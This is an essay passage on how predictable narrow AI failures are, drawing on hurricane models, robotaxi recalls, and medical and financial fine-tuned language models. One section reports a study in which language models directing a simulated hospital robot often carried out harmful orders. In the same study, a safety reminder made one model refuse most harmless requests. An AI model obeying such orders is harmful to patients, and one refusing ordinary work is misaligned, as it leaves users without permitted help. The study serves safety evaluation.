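A second reason many AI models underestimate strong winds, separate from their rarity, is that the ERA5 data they train on is too coarse. Its cells are about 28 km wide, too wide to capture the narrow ring of fastest wind around a storm's center. *3DTCR* (2026) found that ERA5 and FuXi, a Chinese model, both underestimate winds more as storms get stronger. FuXi's typical error was already 19 meters per second (about 42 mph) only six hours into a forecast, when the weather has had little time to change unexpectedly.

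DeepMind addressed this by adding better data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte table of the positions, sizes and maximum winds of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model produces 50 or more possible outcomes for each forecast, so forecasters can see the range.

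On storms from 2023 and 2024, DeepMind's model had an average error in position five days ahead of 230 km, against 370 km for the European weather center's system, the leading conventional one. At three days, its wind forecasts were 3.75 knots (4.3 mph) more accurate than those of the specialized American hurricane model. It also did better on rapid intensification, a jump in wind speed of at least 35 mph within a day. Alet and colleagues score this by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. DeepMind's model scored 0.5, and the others scored just below 0.3.

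The results held up in live use. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the five-day position error was about 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for the main American global model, according to heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September DeepMind's model was again the most accurate on storm paths, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models initially pointed toward Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start.

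Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. Their results don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, in which forecasts of strong storms failed after Sun and colleagues removed such storms from the training data. DeepMind's forecasts improved because it added better records of strong storms to the training data.

### Melissa and Beryl

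Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 mph, among the strongest ever recorded in the Atlantic. Michigan Public (2025) reported that DeepMind's model correctly predicted both the path and Category 5 strength a week before the storm hit, when other models disagreed about the path. Slides from NOAA, the hurricane center's parent agency, rank DeepMind's path forecasts first among the models and level with or slightly ahead of the official forecast.

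Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) found in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the official forecasts of Melissa's wind speed beat every model at nearly every time range. The forecasters could see the models' output, and Cangialosi and colleagues credit AI ensembles, along with better regional models, for making them more willing to forecast extreme strengthening.

Hurricane Beryl, which in 2024 reached Category 5 earlier in the season than any other Atlantic storm on record, was harder to forecast. *FAST-ML* (2026) compared DeepMind's model with one that combines physics and machine learning. The combined model's average forecast came closer to Beryl's peak strength but was still too low.

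Researchers at the University at Albany found the same tendency in a broader evaluation of DeepMind's model on 385 cyclones from June 2022 to May 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). The model beat the US government's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days, but it tended to underestimate the greatest strength a storm might reach, performed better in some oceans than others, and gave ranges of outcomes that were too narrow. DeepMind also found that the model's ranges for wind speed were slightly too narrow. The model's successor, *WeatherNext 3* (2026), is a little more accurate but gives even narrower ranges, possibly because the larger model overfits the cyclone data.

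Chalumeau and colleagues found that a closely related DeepMind model also forecast peak winds that were too weak, although it located storms more accurately than the European system in about 90% of 41 cases. But they measured the winds on the coarse global grid rather than from the separate cyclone output that DeepMind designed to fix this problem.

None of these storms tested the limit that Sun and colleagues found. Melissa was extreme for Jamaica, but Hurricane Patricia was stronger, reaching 215 mph in the eastern Pacific in 2015. It is still unknown how DeepMind's model would perform on a storm stronger than any in its training data, and a warming climate makes such a storm more likely.

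### A confidence score and a physical limit

AlphaFold gives a confidence score with each prediction, which can warn users of likely errors even if they don't know what was in the training data. For an ordinary protein, the score comes close to passing the test of identifying individual errors in advance. Neither KataGo nor the sepsis alerts came close. The score fails when the prediction resembles a real structure but not the one the user needs, because the protein has a second shape, lacks its usual partner or has lost its binding site. Biologists now know these kinds of error well, but they still can't tell from the score alone which confident predictions contain them.

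Before the season begins, forecasters can look up the strongest cyclone in a weather model's training data, and they know the model is likely to underestimate any stronger one. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* notes that forecasters can adjust for a systematic underestimate. This works as long as the model still ranks storms by strength.

But forecasters can use the limit only if they know that a storm will cross it, which is what they need the forecast for. In half of the tests by Sun and colleagues, the storm was still weak when the forecast began, so its starting conditions were well within the training data and a filter for unfamiliar inputs would not have rejected them.

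Hurricane forecasters can compare the AI model with conventional ones that calculate storms from physics, and when the two kinds disagree, they have a reason to doubt both. Alet and colleagues found that conventional models' errors often resembled each other more than they resembled those of their AI model. Adding the AI model to the hurricane center's usual average of models cut the position error by 28% and the wind-speed error by 6%.

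Biologists are less able than weather forecasters to catch errors by comparing AI models, because AlphaFold 3 and its three rivals were trained largely on the same archive and all placed ATP in a site that could no longer hold it. To be sure of a prediction, biologists need a laboratory experiment, which can take months, while a hurricane forecast can be checked within days.

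## Driverless cars inside and outside their approved conditions

A company that runs driverless cars has to write down the cars' limits before they carry passengers, whereas forecasters have to work out a weather model's limits from its training data. No other narrow system in wide use has its limits stated so explicitly in advance. Marcus cites Waymo's cars as an example of narrow AI that won't misbehave.

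### The operational design domain

Engineers call these written limits the operational design domain. SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road types, speeds, weather, time of day and location. A robotaxi's domain might cover driving on mapped streets in Phoenix with speed limits up to 45 mph, day or night, in light rain but not in snow.

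Waymo runs its robotaxis at Level 4 of SAE's scale of automation. A Level 4 car does all the driving inside its operating domain, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. If the car is about to leave that domain, or a sensor fails, the software has to carry out a minimal-risk maneuver by itself, bringing the car to a stable stop, preferably out of traffic.

Regulators use the domain too. Under the rules California adopted in 2018, a company that wanted a driverless permit had to describe its domain and certify that its cars could not drive themselves outside it. It also had to name common conditions that the cars could not handle reliably. The rules' examples included snow, fog and construction zones.

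The domain is the closest thing in everyday use to the "validity envelope" of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, but it contains the conditions the designers had in mind, whereas the envelope contains only conditions in which someone has measured good performance. The domain also describes settings rather than events. Software can check a map and a weather report before a trip, but neither will show that a child is about to run into the road. Restricting driving to the domain can therefore keep out-of-scope inputs away from the car, but it does much less about rare events within the domain.

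### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The car was driving itself in clear weather on a route Uber had mapped for testing, so it was within its approved conditions.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. But Uber's software did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as one. It kept switching her label between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other." After each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was walking into the car's lane. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before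 the impact and then waited one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking at false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

Uber had specified where its car could drive but had not accounted for people crossing the road between crosswalks. This happens every day, and any licensed driver would expect to see it there.

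The Cruise crash, on October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, was much stranger. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise acknowledged in its recall filing that the car should have stayed where it was.

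Pulling over is a standard minimal-risk maneuver, because a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here, pulling over caused the worst part of the accident. The software chose the maneuver based on the same misreading of the scene that had made a fallback necessary. A fallback that depends on the system's own perception can't protect against errors in that perception.

Cruise had planned for collisions but not for a person under the car. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver, so Cruise could not have relied on road experience to reveal the problem.

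### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator.

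The software had a feature that moved a car along if it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. The feature had not caused this problem until a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to make room.

An update to one part of the software had made an older part dangerous, even though the streets, the buses and the domain had not changed. This is close to what Dobbe means by the curse of flexibility. It also limits what a good test record can establish, since the record covers only the release that was tested.

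Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and by November 17 Waymo had installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after that date, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

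At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

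The Austin car's failure was more visible than most systems' would have been. The car flagged the right uncertainty at the right moment, but the person who was supposed to catch the error made it. Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on March 25, Audacy reported. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

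### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections, some for long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its software treats them as four-way stops, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many did this at once that the requests piled up, and the cars waited in the road for answers.

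A test of one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed that requests for help can arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 15 requests a minute. If 10 arrive each minute, cars rarely wait long. If 20 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute and reaches 300 cars after an hour. Each car behaves as designed, but asking for help is a safe response only if most of the fleet doesn't need help at the same time.

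### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

In its 2026 recalls, Waymo tried to fix a weakness by changing the conditions in which its cars were allowed to drive. On April 20, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the software detected water that might be impassable and slowed the car but did not stop it. Slowing down may have been the default because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous.

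The same day, Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This restriction is sensible but imprecise, because Waymo can't know in advance where water will collect. It has to exclude the weather and roads that make flooding likely, which also rules out many trips that would have gone well.

Construction zones have been harder to handle. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that the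 software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo again restricted freeway driving, which it began to resume on June 25 after updating the software.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6. Waymo released another update on November 6. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that were marked as closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

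California then banned Waymo from its freeways, starting November 11. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the state's regulator cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections. The regulator also cited a car that tried to pass police officers while they were slowing traffic. Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere and recalled its 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in late November and that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries.

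By May, anyone following these events could have predicted the kind of error to expect next, though the particular closure that would cause it would have been harder to predict. As with KataGo's rings, the repairs didn't cover the new cases. The errors also come in clusters, unlike human errors. If one driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software and may all make the same mistake.

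Waymo issued a second recall in November because of a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

In a more ordinary incident, on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its technology detected the child as soon as she began to emerge. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA opened an investigation.

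The next table compares the incidents. Waymo doesn't publish every detail of its domain, so "yes" in the second column means the car was on a road and in conditions where Waymo allowed driverless trips.

| Incident | Inside the domain? | Had the developer planned for this kind of event? | Did the car signal trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes | No | 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Yes | For collisions, but not for a person under the car | It registered a crash, but the wrong kind |
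| Waymo, school buses, fall 2025 | Yes | Yes, but an update interfered | None reported |
| Waymo, dark traffic lights, December 2025 | Yes | Yes, but not for so many at once | Yes, more often than staff could answer |
| Waymo, Austin school bus, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but an agent gave the wrong answer |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | It detected the child and braked |
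| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Yes, until Waymo narrowed it that day | Partly, since the software could detect floodwater | It detected the water but didn't stop |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | The freeways were, the closed lanes weren't | Yes, at the latest after April | None reported |
| Waymo, officer directing traffic, 2026 | Yes | Yes, but not for a blocked view | None reported |

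The list of accidents shows that cars can still meet surprises inside their operational design domains. The second column doesn't show that these domains are useless, because the list leaves out the snowstorms and unmapped roads that kept cars parked. It therefore contains mostly events that a domain can't prevent.

### What the crash rates measure

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless very good. Its latest figures cover more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

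reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) / (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which the other two columns follow.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,025 | about 185 |
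| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 80 |

The injury figure has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. The fleet has since driven about 38 times as far and expanded to new cities, yet the early result would have been an almost exact forecast of the current reduction. By contrast, Epic's published results for its first sepsis model were a poor guide to how it performed in hospitals.

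Insurance claims also support the finding. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

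The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars with 222 billion driven by humans. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. The study ended in 2024, before Waymo opened to the public in Austin, so the Austin result may rest on too few miles to be reliable.

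The estimate for serious injuries is less certain than the one for all injuries because it depends on about three crashes. If such crashes occur independently, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, given chance alone. Deaths are even harder to measure because, at the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over the distance Waymo has covered.

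This is consistent with the recalls, because a car that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a construction zone without a collision doesn't add to the crash rate. NHTSA's school bus filing lists 12 citations and no collisions, so those incidents didn't affect Waymo's crash statistics.

The human benchmarks also cover surface streets, as Waymo explains, so they are weak evidence about freeways. The 270 million miles combine many software releases. The release that caused the school bus problem was in wide use for only about two months, so an average over several years would not reveal a moderate increase in risk.

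The evidence that Waymo's error rate can be forecast is therefore stronger than the evidence that its kinds of error can be known beforehand. The crash rate is more useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver on city streets. A school district has more reason to care about the kinds of error, because it needs to know whether next month's software will still stop for its buses.

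### General models inside the car

Driving systems have also become less narrow. In 2024, Waymo presented EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Google's general model Gemini. In December 2025, Waymo described the software in its cars as having two main parts. The faster part merges data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The slower part, a vision-language model trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, helps with rare scenes. In Waymo's example, the lane next to a burning vehicle may be clear, but a car that can recognize the fire can choose another route.

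Broad training gives the car some information about things that rarely appear in driving data. But it makes the car's behavior harder to characterize, because nobody can list everything a model like Gemini has learned or predict which cues it will use in an unfamiliar scene.

The exclusion claim is in much less danger, because the system's output is still only a path for a car to follow.

The incidents are still fair evidence about narrow systems. Uber's 2018 software had no general model. In its recall filings, Waymo attributes the later failures to driving-specific problems, such as a rule about blocking buses and the ranking of freeway hazards, and doesn't mention a language model. The crash record is harder to attribute to specialization, because some of the later miles may have depended on knowledge that Gemini gained from text and images unrelated to driving.

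## Medical language models and clinical assistants compared with general models

Researchers can study how medical training changes a language model's errors by putting the same questions to the model with and without that training. This is possible because developers of medical models take a general model whose weights anyone can download and train it further on medical text. Waymo's software is harder to study this way because nobody outside the company can test it with and without the model it trained using Gemini.

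Most of the models in these comparisons are small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and much weaker than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. They still matter because a hospital can run them on its own computers without sending patient data to another company.

### Similar overall risk, different errors

Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, asked three medical models and three general ones 200 questions from real patients. Three other language models then rated how much harm a patient could suffer by acting on each answer, whether or not the answer was true.

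The judges looked for six kinds of risky language: instructions to start or stop a treatment, warnings against combining drugs, doses, advice on how urgently to get care, instructions or warnings about "high-alert" drugs such as insulin, and unhedged claims. They scored each kind from 0 to 5. For example, "try a saline rinse" rates a 1 and "stop your insulin" rates a 5. An answer's overall score is the score of its most dangerous element.

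The table shows each model's average overall risk, followed by the change in average severity from the general model to the medical one.

| General model → medical model | Overall risk | Unhedged claims | High-alert drugs | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral | 1.43 → 1.41 | +0.20 | −0.15 | No clear change |
| Phi-3.5-mini → OpenBioLLM | 1.24 → 1.33 | +0.26 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 → Med42 | 1.28 → 1.25 | No clear change | No clear change | −0.13 |

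Overall risk hardly differed between the medical and general models, but two of the three medical models made more overconfident assertions and mentioned high-alert drugs less often. One patient asked whether MetroGel, an antibiotic gel, would have worked if the problem had been bacterial vaginosis. Mistral, the general model, hedged and recommended an examination. BioMistral, its medical counterpart, stated twice that the gel is not recommended for genital warts, which the patient hadn't mentioned.

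The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The second row compares OpenBioLLM, which is built on Meta's Llama 3, with Microsoft's Phi, so medical training may not explain the difference. Only one of the two pairs with a shared origin shows the pattern. The judges also disagreed most about the two categories that changed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.31 for overconfident assertions and 0.19 for high-alert drugs. Doshi considers the direction of the change reliable, but not the scores of individual answers.

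The category of overconfident assertions also includes statements that lack words like "may" and "consult," even if they are correct. Fewer mentions of high-alert drugs could mean fewer dangerous instructions or fewer useful warnings.

A clinic that has studied Mistral's errors can't assume that BioMistral makes the same ones, and it can't predict BioMistral's behavior from Med42's results. Checking answers for missing facts won't reveal the risky ones either. For 50 of the questions, doctors had listed the facts that a good answer must contain, and an answer's risk score was almost unrelated to how many of those facts it left out.

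### A bias toward "jargon"

A less accurate model can make errors that are easier to describe. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. UltraMedical picked the correct definition of a medical term from five options 74.1% of the time and Llama 76.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. In a second test, the models read a line from a patient's record and decided whether a particular word was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand. Llama scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

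One model was right and the other wrong on 565 of the 2,990 items in the second test. In 563 of those cases, UltraMedical answered "jargon" and Llama answered "not jargon." UltraMedical called "tablet" and "addiction" jargon, for example. Anyone who knows about a bias this consistent can discount it.

UltraMedical's confidence scores would not help anyone find the errors, though. Keng and Sun found that the model was overconfident on both tests, and that its accuracy was lower than its confidence when its confidence was high, which is when users are most inclined to trust an answer.

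This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the fault may lie in how UltraMedical's developers trained it rather than in medical training itself. Keng and Sun tried to train their own version under controlled conditions but couldn't produce one good enough to test.

### Reading vital signs in a new format

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can handle measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Its 1,624 questions about hospital records present the same measurements in different formats, including structured fields and wording taken from real clinical notes. Moving from fields to notes is a small distribution shift because only the text around the numbers changes.

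In one task, the models had to find when a vital sign peaked, hit its lowest point or first crossed a threshold.

| General model | Score, fields → notes | Medical version | Score, fields → notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 63% → 40% | MedGemma | 2% → 2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53% → 47% | MediPhi | 30% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 | 67% → 53% | Meditron3 (Qwen version) | 36% → 34% |
| Llama 3.1 | 18% → 26% | Meditron3 (Llama version) | 2% → 3% |
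| Llama 3.1 | 18% → 26% | UltraMedical | 27% → 19% |
| Llama 3.1 | 18% → 26% | Huatuo-o1 | 50% → 28% |

The first four medical models did much worse than the models they came from. The gap was also wide in arithmetic, where MediPhi answered 22% of questions correctly from structured fields and Phi-3.5-mini answered 75.8%. Phi-3.5-mini ran in its reasoning mode, which may explain some of that gap. Bad formatting may also partly explain MedGemma's 2%, since an answer counted only if its date and time matched exactly.

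Nguyen and colleagues found that medical models generally lost less accuracy when the format changed. This could make their error rates in a new setting easier to forecast, and for MedGemma the forecast would have been almost perfect. But MedGemma's accuracy started at 2% and could hardly fall further, so that predictability isn't useful.

UltraMedical and Huatuo-o1, whose developers trained them on worked reasoning steps, are the exceptions. Both beat Llama 3.1 on this task when the data was in structured fields, but their scores dropped much more when it was in notes. In arithmetic, UltraMedical fell from 67% to 43% while Llama rose from 61% to 66%. A hospital that compared the two on structured fields would have chosen UltraMedical, even though it was the worse model for doctors' notes.

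### Harmful orders to a hospital robot

Medical training could still be worthwhile if it ruled out the worst behavior. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested this with a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave 72 language models 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. Another language model judged that, on average, 54% of the responses broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

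Nakao and Takemoto paired the 14 medical models among the 72 with general counterparts. Seven of the 14 had fewer violations than their counterparts, and the average difference was 3 percentage points, well within chance. The UltraMedical models had fewer violations, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models had more. MedGemma had more in its small version and fewer in its large one. Among the models with public weights, size and release date predicted violation rates much better than medical specialization did, with larger and newer models committing fewer violations.

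So the evidence here doesn't support the exclusion claim. Unlike AlphaFold, a medical language model can still write any plan that the robot can execute.

Nakao and Takemoto also added a reminder to be responsible and avoid harmful content to the prompts of the 17 models with the most violations. Most became slightly safer, but MedGemma's small version began refusing 96% of harmless requests, up from 7%. At least 72% of each model's responses to harmful orders still counted as violations, including MedGemma's. A hospital that added such a reminder to the robot's instructions could have disabled it for ordinary work without making it safe.

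### Better results for medical training

Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge simple medical statements, such as that a certain drug is dangerous for people with a certain condition. Two medical models, Meditron and Me-LLaMA, got 82% and 83% right, about the same as OpenAI's models. Three-quarters of the statements were false, so always answering "false" would have scored 75%. Small general models scored lower than that.

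The medical models were also better calibrated than the small general models, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But Li and colleagues didn't compare the medical models with the models they were built from, so they can't show that medical training improved calibration. They describe Meditron's calibration as "far from satisfactory" because the model was overconfident in the middle range. Me-LLaMA's confidence was close to its accuracy from about 50% upward.

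In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) compared three general models before and after medical training. They trained the models on 7.3 million German medical web pages, then merged each with its original version by combining the two sets of weights. The two 7-billion-parameter models improved on German medical exams by 6 to 7 percentage points on average. A language model checked 216 answers from each version and found far fewer cases of overconfidence and contradiction after the training.

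After medical training, however, Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, up from 12. The Qwen model did not develop this problem, and its typing errors fell from 118 to 41, while Mistral's rose from 85 to 125. It would be hard to predict from these results which of these changes the same training would produce in a third model.

A German doctor notices language mixing at once but may not notice an unjustified tone of certainty, so the training replaced some of Mistral's hard-to-notice failures with obvious ones. The largest model, with 24 billion weights, made few errors of any kind before or after training. If larger models generally change less, results from small medical models may be a poor guide to the large ones that companies build products on.

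### Invented figures in financial summaries

The problem also occurs in finance. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral 7B to summarize company reports, so their general and specialized models share an origin. They trained one version on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. They trained another on financial questions and calculations as well, and expected people to see this addition as a remedy for numerical mistakes.

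Of the original model's 240 summaries, 5.4% were counted as containing sums of money that weren't in the source, but many of these were false alarms in which the model had copied a real figure. The rate was 82.5% after training on financial writing and 90.8% after the extra training on questions and calculations. When the source contained no sums of money, the original model almost never invented one, while the specialized versions did so at least 90% of the time.

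A model trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of test problems, while the original model did so on none. It still invented more numbers than the original, so poor arithmetic wasn't the reason. The training had never taught it when to leave a number out.

These errors are also unusually easy to recognize. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from the version trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those from the version with extra training. A simple text search would catch many of the errors. The specialized models' failures are better known in this comparison, but the models are plainly the worse choice, because filtering out so many wrong summaries would leave an office with little to use.

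Li and Liu used a small training set, much of it artificial, so a bank with better data might get better results. Their experiment still shows that a model can sound more like a financial analyst while becoming much less reliable.

### How further training causes these errors

Further training often continues the process that produced the general model, but with text from one field. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty

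L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token that actually comes next, and p is the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, so any change that helps the model predict medical text reduces L. L doesn't measure skills that the text doesn't require. If a medical corpus has little arithmetic, the model can get worse at subtracting blood pressures without any increase in L.

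Tone can change in the same way. Medical papers are written for specialists and rarely include advice to ask a doctor. Doshi suggests that BioMistral picked up its confident style from these papers, while Med42, trained on clinical instructions and answers, did not. This is plausible, but Doshi has not yet checked how often hedging appears in the training texts.

Keng and Sun looked for the source of UltraMedical's bias in its internal components. A language model's final score for each answer is roughly a sum of contributions from many components, so researchers can measure which answer each one pushes the model toward. The components most useful for recognizing jargon were largely the same in Llama and UltraMedical. The medical training seems to have strengthened some that already pushed toward the answer "jargon," rather than building new knowledge. When Keng and Sun reduced the influence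 of the components that contributed most to the bias, UltraMedical's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. This corrected 270 false alarms but caused 146 new misses. Their method measures only direct contributions, so it could have missed changes that work through other components.

The model probably invents cash flows because it learns from its examples that a financial summary includes a sentence about cash flow, so it begins one for every report. Once it has written "operating cash flow of USD," a number has to follow. If the report has none to copy, the model probably continues with one it memorized in training. Li and Liu call this "template injection." Practice with calculations makes a number even more likely at that point.

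Developers can reduce these effects by merging the new model with the original, as Doll and colleagues did, or by including worked reasoning or conversations with patients in the training data. But each method has side effects, and other experiments have found that narrow training can spread harmful behavior to unrelated tasks. Buyers can't tell from the label "medical" which method a model's developers used.

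### OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI

Doctors are more likely to use a finished clinical assistant than a small model like BioMistral. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. Its maker estimates that 40% of physicians use it, according to a news article by Spichak for the medical publisher JMIR. UpToDate Expert AI is a similar assistant from a long-established medical reference work. Both use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents before answering.

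Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that people often present clinical assistants as safer or more reliable than general models. In their comparison, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than two clinical assistants on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench, both public tests. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and HealthBench contains health conversations with criteria for grading each answer.

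Nature Medicine published a revised version in June 2026, with the reviewers' comments and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and that another OpenAI model had scored highest. The general models might also have seen the public test questions in training. The researchers had typed questions into the assistants' websites but used a programming interface for the general models, a difference that can change the length and style of answers. They couldn't remove it because the assistants offered no such interface.

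To answer the main objection, the study added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview (the summary above search results) | 3.27 |
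| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical assistants. OpenEvidence's clarity score of 2.84 accounts for a good part of its low overall rating. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three.

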